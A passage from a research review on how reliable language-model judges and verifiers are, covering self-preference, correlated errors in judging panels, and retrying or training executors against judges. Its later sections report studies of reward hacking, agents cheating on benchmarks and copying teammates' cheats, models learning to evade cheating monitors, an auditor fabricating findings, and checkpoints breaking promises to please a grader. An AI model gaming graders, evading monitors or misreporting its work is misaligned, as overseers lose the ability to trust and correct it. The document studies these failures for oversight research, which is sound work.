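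Jin and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism, and a familiar style of answer may also contribute. The cause matters for choosing a judge because, if judges approve answers they would have reached themselves, a model from another developer is no safer on questions where it makes the same mistake as the executor.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings, because the models are small, mostly four to eight billion parameters, and medical images seem to be unusually hard to check. In a smaller comparison, five models' false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. But all six own-error estimates are in the same direction, and the grid shows that neither general leniency nor generally convincing errors can fully explain the effect.

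Verifiers can also miss errors in others' work that they seldom make themselves. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as both a writer and a checker of mathematical proofs. Errors of reasoning or structure appeared in only 28 of its own 94 failed proofs, but in 99 of the 112 invalid proofs it approved. A weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, approved 251 invalid proofs with almost the same mix of errors. These counts don't show what share of each kind of error the models missed, and the test set may simply contain many errors of reasoning and structure.

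### When the verdict becomes feedback

A false approval does more damage if the executor uses it to decide what to do next. Jin and colleagues had each model answer a question, judge its answer, explain the verdict and then answer again with that feedback, for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy across all questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop introduced more errors than it fixed.

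A lenient judge is enough to cause most of this, because approval gives the executor no reason to change its answer. Every version of the loop used the same model as executor and judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the own-error effect added. MirageCheck, a redesigned check that still used the same model, kept accuracy near its starting level.

### Errors in a model's own words

The audit's judges worked in fresh conversations, but many agents review their work in the same conversation where they produced it, which creates a separate problem.

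*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. In 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. With a drop of that size, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. The models were able to correct many of the errors that they left uncorrected in their own replies.

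Tsui attributes the gap to training examples that are almost entirely polished answers, with no mistakes that are then corrected. Retraining one small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its gap by 76%. Models with reasoning training showed little or no gap, and some did slightly better with errors in their own reply. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training raises false acceptance in self-checks, but the two findings involve different kinds of errors. Most of the errors in Tsui's tests came from outside the model being tested, whereas a reasoning model's own errors are the ones left after it has had a chance to correct itself.

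Real errors were much harder to catch. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Jin and colleagues' models corrected a similar share, 8%, when they solved a question again, although the tasks were different. The models may not know how to correct the remaining errors, in which case changing the apparent author wouldn't help.

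*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in newer models when they rate code. GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated them, and each project's tests then determined which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated good patches from bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the rating came in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when the patch and the rating were in one reply. Ratings were inflated more for wrong patches than for correct ones.

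Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches. A model's ratings rose mainly for patches it had written itself, and much less for another model's patch placed in its own turn. In a related test, telling the model who had written a patch made little difference. Starting a fresh conversation therefore seems an easy improvement for any agent that reviews its own work. It isn't a complete fix, though, because the judges in the medical audit had fresh conversations and still favoured their own errors. The score of 0.99 also suggests that the wrong patches in this test were easy to recognise.

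### Preferring an answer and missing an error

Measuring a judge's self-preference, its tendency to choose its own output when comparing two, is different from measuring its false acceptance. A judge might rank its own wrong answer above another model's and still reject both, while a judge with no such preference might approve both.

Some self-preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models choose their own work more often largely because it is better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, persisted mainly on questions the judge couldn't answer well itself. This is closer to a verifier missing an error than self-preference in general is, but a judge that finds a question hard might also choose wrong answers written by other models.

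*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) added the missing comparison by having judges choose between their own inferior answer and a better one, then between another model's inferior answer and the same better one. On a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only 19 points were specific to its own work. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points.

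Across all the tests, this comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. That average is probably too high, because some judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own. The calculation counts these cases as reductions of more than 100%, which offset the results from judges with a real preference. Several larger models still favoured their own answers by 10 to 20 points or more.

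Roytburg and colleagues also ran a version in which the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but noisier, which is some evidence that the remaining preference involves more than agreement with the judge's own conclusion. The medical audit couldn't establish this. However, the judges in this study chose between two answers and could often see the correct one, whereas a verifier that receives a single result has no second answer to compare it with.

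Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this by training student models on one model's text and having that model or a related one judge them. The leakage score averaged 23.6% when the judge had generated the training text, 8.9% when another model in its series had, and 2.8% when the text came from a different series in the same family. The bias affects which answers a judge prefers, so it can distort a ranking even if none of the answers is wrong. It weakened quickly as the models became less closely related, so a single "same-family" category for the models in a pipeline can combine pairs with quite different degrees of bias.

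### A fresh session or another developer's model

A judge from another developer doesn't always do clearly better than the model that wrote the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's writing (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviewers received an F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors they found with the share of their reports that matched one. A fresh session of the same Claude model scored 28.6%, and GPT-5.4, which Song treats as the strongest outside reviewer, scored 32.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 30 samples the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

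The result was clearer with two reviews. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two Claude reviews. But on 29 of the items, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was a stronger reviewer than Claude, rather than because the two reviewers were different models.

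The records also have serious problems, all of which Song reports, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The Claude reviews survive only as transcribed summaries. Song discarded one run of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The Claude results used in the main comparison varied widely, with 56, 37 and 29 errors found in three runs. A program matched the findings to the errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted what they found.

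The planted errors also limit what the experiment can show about shared blind spots. According to the logs, Claude inserted them on instruction rather than making them unknowingly, so an own-error effect would have had little chance to appear. The experiment is better evidence of how well reviewers find deliberate faults than of whether they share an executor's misconceptions.

A second look by the same model should also help in some cases. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the verifier can have information and a task that the executor lacked. It can compare several attempts and investigate their disagreements, concentrate on one claim, or look up a source that none of the attempts used. But shared blind spots can remain if the verifier doesn't examine a required claim. At the refund desk, a same-model judge would have a reason to look up the restocking clause if two attempts read it differently,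 but might never open the policy if both misread it in the same way.

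## Surveys of shared errors across models and judging panels

Replacing a same-model judge with one from another developer reduces shared errors only if the new judge and the executor tend to fail on different tasks. Several surveys measure this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Most compare models' own answers or verdicts, not a verifier's approvals of one executor's work, so they provide only indirect evidence about pipelines.

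### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

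Suppose a judge checks answers to four-option questions by solving each question itself and approving the executor's answer if it matches its own. If the judge also gets half of the executor's failed questions wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it approves 30% of the executor's wrong answers. If it chose randomly among the wrong options in those cases, it would approve about 17%.

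The random baseline is probably too low, though. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models with nothing in common could choose the same one. Two good models will also make the same "error" where the answer key is wrong.

Pairs of models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or when both were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical errors by about 2 points, while it rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer (7 points) or an architecture (8 points) had a larger effect than accuracy (5 points).

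Knowing who developed two models also doesn't always reveal how closely they are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

One study used a single model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the grading model, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which were often right on questions the grading model got wrong.

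### Similarity adjusted for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, remove this effect with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If both are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, they agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong one 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), for a chance agreement of 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that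 are both nearly undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ.

The chance calculation treats all questions as equally hard, so differences in difficulty can raise κ even for models that have nothing else in common, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of programmers.

Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The correlation between similarity and score, adjusted for the marked model's accuracy, was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones.

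These are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. The same pattern would appear if judges approved any answer that matched their own conclusion, as the judges in the medical audit probably did.

Among 130 open models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even between models from different developers. So even if stronger judges show less favouritism towards similar models, they may share more errors with the executors they check.

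### What a panel of nine is worth

The usual argument for a panel comes from Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

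For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A formula from survey sampling converts the average φ into effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average φ of 0.391 give 9/4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. A bigger panel would hardly help, because five judges already give 1.96 and no number of judges with the same average correlation could give more than about 2.6.

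The table compares the panel with its best member and with a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error pattern but errs independently of the others. The second and third rows are similar language tasks, and the RewardBench task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
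| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Without labelled data, a designer can't know which judge is best, so the fairer comparison is with an average member of the panel. In the main test, the average member was right 67.5% of the time, and voting added 4.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering didn't help. It raised the correlation and cut the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

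### Shared errors or shared readings

The main objection to these figures is that the answer key treats the majority label as correct. People often disagree about these sentences, so the majority label may be only the more popular of two reasonable readings. If nine models all prefer the other reading, the calculation counts nine correlated errors, though it is debatable whether any of them is wrong.

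Some of the evidence supports this. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 of the 1,000 items, and 36 of those were in the most disputed third. For 22 of them, fewer than half the annotators agreed on any one label.

Disputed items can't fully explain the correlation between models. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.30. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the main dataset would provide about 5.8 effective votes. The models therefore share a reading more than people do, but that reading isn't necessarily wrong.

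When judges are rarely wrong, a few mistakes in the answer key can produce a large correlation between their measured errors. This weakens RewardBench as a reply, even though its answers are fixed and the panel had even fewer effective votes there. Suppose nine judges each misjudge 5% of items, independently of one another, and 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. Nearly all the judges will be marked wrong on that 2%, so the measured φ will be about 0.25 and the panel will appear to have only three effective votes.

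*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, with inexpensive 2026 language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier, from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also repeated these errors.

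The human label is also most likely to be faulty where these confident errors occur. On six of the seven datasets with rating scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the instructions. If so, adding judges that read the same instructions wouldn't help.

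### Can better voting rules help?

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. Weighting by each judge's accuracy raised the main result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Weighting by the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

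Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote. The results don't establish a claim that general, because the formula for effective votes uses only the average correlation, and the full pattern of votes can contain more information.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) combines judges' votes using a model of how strongly each pair tends to vote together. The strength can differ between items whose true label is yes and items whose true label is no. Suppose two of three judges usually agree when the right answer is no and usually disagree when it is yes. If those two vote yes and the third votes no, the majority vote is yes, but no can be the likelier answer because the two agreed.

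With six judges, this method correctly decided whether a passage answers a question 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a simple majority vote. On toxic comments the figures were 79% and 69%, and on summaries 68% and 60%. The method needed no labelled answers, but it did need the judges' votes on 1,000 to 3,000 items. The tasks differ from Kohli's, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that simple reweighting helps little, while modelling the dependence between judges can help more if there are enough votes to fit the model.

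### Same family or another family

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) compared judges within and across families more directly in *SynthAVE*, a dataset from Amazon. They used seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges, to check 12,726 product descriptions. Each judge decided whether a description supported a stated attribute, such as a silver finish, contradicted it or left it open. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family, meaning the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 across families. The 0.53 figure is therefore not an estimate for two different models from one developer. Together, the 21 judges amounted to about 2.6 effective votes.

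Kohli's panel had two such pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The table shows what each correlation would mean for two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on the same item 9% of the time. The RewardBench correlations are approximate, calculated from the published average and difference.

| Comparison | φ, same family | φ, different families | Both wrong, same family | Both wrong, different families |
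|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 | 18% | 17% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 0.54 | 0.43 | 20% | 18% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 20% | 16% |

On these figures, switching to a different model family removes between a tenth and a third of the shared errors beyond those expected if models erred independently. The upper figure comes from using a different model instead of the same model with a new prompt.

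Which models are on the panel matters more than whether they share a developer. In Kohli's main test, the three pairs of judges with the most correlated errors each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (φ = 0.60), while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest (φ = 0.16). If each judge were wrong on 30% of items, both judges in the first pair would be wrong on 22% of items, compared with 12% for the second pair. Taking the most accurate judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average seven-judge panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

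In the ICML 2026 version of their work, Balasubramanian and colleagues report a different measure, the coupling between two judges. A positive coupling means a yes from one judge makes a yes from the other more likely, even when the true label and all other votes stay the same. The table gives average couplings.

| Pair of judges | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different families | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |
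| Two Anthropic models | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Two Meta models | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| Two DeepSeek models | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |

The paper describes couplings within model families as consistently higher than those across families, but on summaries the DeepSeek coupling is slightly below the cross-family one. The panel had only two DeepSeek models, so that figure comes from a single pair and is weak evidence either way. The size of the family effect varies by task, from small for relevance to large for toxicity. Couplings exclude any dependence between two judges that runs through the other judges, so their sizes can't be compared with the correlations in the previous table.

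For the same budget, using judges from different families does seem worthwhile. In *SynthAVE*, three judges from three families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The full panel reached about 95%, and the best single judge 92.1%. The panel's lead over the best judge is less certain than it looks, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. An expert who audited 400 of these cases overturned the label in 3% of them. Correcting such errors could leave the panel's lead intact or eliminate it, depending on how the best judge voted in those cases.

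Asking one model repeatedly is even less dependable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared single verdicts with a majority of nine from the same model. On coding agents' work, majority voting improved five of six models by 0.6 to 4.0 points but made GPT-OSS-120B 3.6 points worse. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the criteria, and extra votes made the final verdict on those criteria more likely to be wrong.

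### Judges whose errors seldom overlapped

The same paper contains an apparent counterexample to Kohli. The error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% when the models checked research reports and 20.6% when they checked coding agents' work. The paper treats this overlap as surprisingly low and concludes that strong verifiers are not interchangeable.

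The paper doesn't define overlap, but it most naturally means the number of errors two judges share divided by the number made by at least one of them, averaged over the three pairs. Based on their published scores, these models were wrong on roughly 5% to 9% of the research criteria and 11% to 15% of the coding criteria. Independent judges with those error rates would overlap by about 4% on research and 7% on coding, so the measured overlaps are three to four times what chance would produce.

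These error rates are approximate because the published scores give equal weight to criteria the work met and criteria it failed. But chance would explain the overlaps only if the judges were wrong on about 28% and 34% of criteria, far above the rates implied by their scores. If overlap instead means the share of one judge's errors that another repeats, chance would produce about 7% and 13%, and the measured figures are roughly 2 and 1.5 times as high.

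Raw overlap also can't be compared between studies with different error rates. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so even independent judges would have overlapped by about 19%. With the average cross-family correlation Kohli measured (φ = 0.39), the overlap would be around 42%. On the first reading, the overlaps in the rubric study correspond to a φ of 0.22 to 0.24, which is lower but still well above zero. Nine judges with a correlation in that range would provide about three effective votes.

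The rubric study may have found less correlation because its answer key was more reliable. Its researchers removed ambiguous criteria, had two groups label everything independently, and resolved each disagreement by rechecking the evidence. These steps would remove many of the shared interpretations that Kohli's calculation counts as errors.

Differences in strictness also keep the overlap in errors low. GPT-5.4 judged coding work more strictly than the other two models, and a false rejection can't coincide with a false approval. Low overlap between a strict judge and a lenient one therefore doesn't show that they catch each other's false approvals, and the paper doesn't report the overlap for false approvals separately.

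### How much agreement adds

In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). The odds that an average judge's verdict was right were about 2 to 1, and unanimity raised them to 10 to 1. If the judges had erred independently, unanimity would have raised them to about 5,000 to 1. Agreement is still somewhat useful for deciding which items a person should review, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

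Unanimity can be much more reliable when the question leaves less room for interpretation. In the *SynthAVE* audit, an expert overturned none of 100 unanimous labels, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. The expert belonged to the research team, but a second annotator who couldn't see the expert's decisions also overturned none.

The error rate of a unanimous vote can be almost zero or one in eleven, so a designer has to measure it on the pipeline's own work. Sending only disagreements to a person won't reveal it. At the refund desk, if three judges from three developers all misread the restocking clause as the executor did, they will approve the refund unanimously and nobody will review it. Scarinci and colleagues, who used this kind of review, estimate that 2.1% of their final labels are wrong, assuming that the expert made no mistakes. On that assumption, all of these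 errors are in cases where the panel's majority agreed with the original label and no person checked the result.

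## What happens when executors are trained or revised against a judge

In many pipelines, the judge's verdict affects what the executor does next. The executor may retry until the judge accepts its work, or revise the work using the judge's comments. A developer may also train the executor on the judge's scores. Each of these gives the executor more chances than a single verdict would to produce work that the judge approves, whether or not the work is right.

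### Retrying until the judge accepts

Suppose an executor is right 20% of the time, and a judge approves 90% of correct work and 30% of wrong work. Out of 1,000 results, the judge approves 180 of the 200 correct ones and 240 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 43% of the work it accepts is correct. In the earlier example, where the executor was right 70% of the time, 87.5% of the work the same judge accepted was correct.

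Retrying increases the number of tasks that end with an accepted answer, but the share of accepted answers that are correct stays at 43% if every attempt has the same chance of being right. With one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, the judge accepts 180 right answers and 240 wrong ones, and 580 tasks end with no accepted answer. With unlimited attempts, it accepts 429 right answers and 571 wrong ones. An executor that is right half the time would do better in a single attempt with no judge. For 90% of the weaker executor's accepted answers to be correct, the judge would have to approve only 2.5% of its wrong results.

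In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined whether a weak model could match a strong one by making enough attempts, as many researchers hoped at the time. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed the tests supplied with two standard benchmarks, and then used more thorough hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with infinitely many tries.

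Part of that relationship follows from how precision is calculated. Precision would fall with the executor's accuracy even if the tests approved the same share of every model's wrong programs, so the result doesn't establish that weaker models make mistakes that are harder to detect. Whether or not they do, the limit on retrying applies to any verifier that approves some wrong results, including the human-written tests in this study. A proof checker approves no invalid proofs, so the only drawback of retrying against one is the computing time.

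Retrying can also lower precision when tasks differ in difficulty. In the table, the executor gets 38% of attempts right on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half, so its average is still 20%. The judge is the same as before. The last column shows the score, with one point added for each right answer and half a point subtracted for each wrong one.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Nothing accepted | Precision | Points |
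|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 580 | 43% | 60 |
| 2 | 267 | 385 | 348 | 41% | 74 |
| 4 | 330 | 533 | 137 | 38% | 64 |
| 10 | 352 | 636 | 12 | 36% | 34 |

Precision falls because the tasks that need many attempts are mostly the hard ones, where almost everything the judge eventually accepts is wrong. Under this scoring, the best limit is two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real programs. They allowed up to 200 attempts per task and penalized a wrong program that passed by up to eight times the value of a right one. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models with a high penalty it could be zero.

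The wrong programs in that study passed because the tests didn't cover their faults. Current agents may also look for ways to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises in which the agent had to find and submit a hidden string. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37% of passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Stricter instructions cut the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. The benchmark correctly checked the string but not how the agent had obtained it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

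### Revising on the judge's comments

When an executor revises its work, it also gets the judge's comments on what to change. This helps if the comments are sound, but it can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and commented on it, and another copy rewrote it. Human annotators scored the essays against the same rubric, without seeing earlier drafts or comments.

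With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge make the same misjudgments because they run on the same model. One of their controls counts against this as the main explanation. Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. That copy had the same weights as the judge that gave inflated scores, so the inflation probably came from the history. For example, a judge that asked for more vivid detail may give a higher score when it sees that the author added some.

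The experiment also varied how many previous rounds each copy saw. The judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ones when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. That result is hard to explain, because one copy then saw more history than in the one-round setting, where the gap did appear. With only 23 essays per setting, the test could also have missed a real gap. The control with no history is easier to interpret, and its result is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' later finding that a model rates its own code more accurately in a fresh conversation.

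Revision can achieve little if the judge approves a wrong answer at the start, as it usually did in the medical correction loop. A rejected attempt can also cause problems by serving as an example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 AI agents, which worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

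Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. If an agent's own rejected attempts affect it in the same way, retries that keep those attempts in context are not independent of each other, contrary to what the retry calculation assumes. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might help, but it would also remove information about what went wrong.

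### Training on the judge's score

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces high-scoring kinds of attempts more often. If the grader is a language-model judge, the executor can learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

A judge's average error rates are a poor guide to what the executor will learn. A judge that approves 90% of correct work and 30% of wrong work rewards correct work more on average. But if it approves one particular kind of error more than 90% of the time, that error receives more reward than correct work, and training will favour it whenever it occurs.

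The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a rewarded behaviour spreads, inspired by population genetics. If the behaviour appears in a share π of attempts, and L is the logarithm of the odds π/(1 − π), then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group of attempts, and κη is a constant of the training method. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread, however well the judge would reward it. With equal advantages, a behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. A short training run might therefore improve an executor before a rare exploit has time to spread, while a longer run with the same judge might make the executor worse.

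Beam's developers found that starting share and reward advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than starting share alone. Their formula describes behaviours in general, so applying it to a judge's blind spot is an extrapolation.

In Rosu and Wang's *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on scores produced misleading narration. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor to investigate other models for concerning behaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a yes-or-no score on models with a behaviour hidden in their instructions. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. These unsupported claims emerged from training, whereas researchers had to write such claims into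 the web agents' reasoning.

Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. In the best version, half of the training used models with no hidden problems. The auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99. Keeping false alarms rare required the models without hidden problems, probably because an auditor trained only on models with them is never penalized for always reporting one. Pairwise comparison doesn't transfer directly to verification, though, because a verifier usually has only one result to assess.

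Training can also collapse into empty answers that the judge rewards. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model on its own ratings, and one outcome was an answer that merely praised itself.

Some developers add a monitor to training, often another judge, and penalise the attempts it flags as cheating. According to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, so a monitor that is useful early in training may later stop detecting cheating. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are cheats and the monitor catches 80, training might eliminate those 80 and leave the 20 that the monitor never catches. The monitor's detection rate would then have dropped from 80% to zero. The remaining 20 would still earn full reward, so further training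 could make them more common.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from flagged attempts into a separate set of weights, which the developer removes after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent cheats that the monitors missed, probably because detected and undetected cheats rely on much of the same learning.

### Learning what the grader wants

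Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and produce it, a more general strategy than any single trick. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this by changing what models believed about their grader.

One study fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The models were checkpoints, or saved stages, from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

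| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before the extra training, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. Later checkpoints also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over style, such as quotation marks. Their choices changed much less when neither party in the conflict was a grader.

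These checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't represent the o3 that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Other models may not develop the tendency at all. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. This was one attempt on one model, and it doesn't explain why the results differed.

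Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make this kind of reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model behind that hypothesis, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare.

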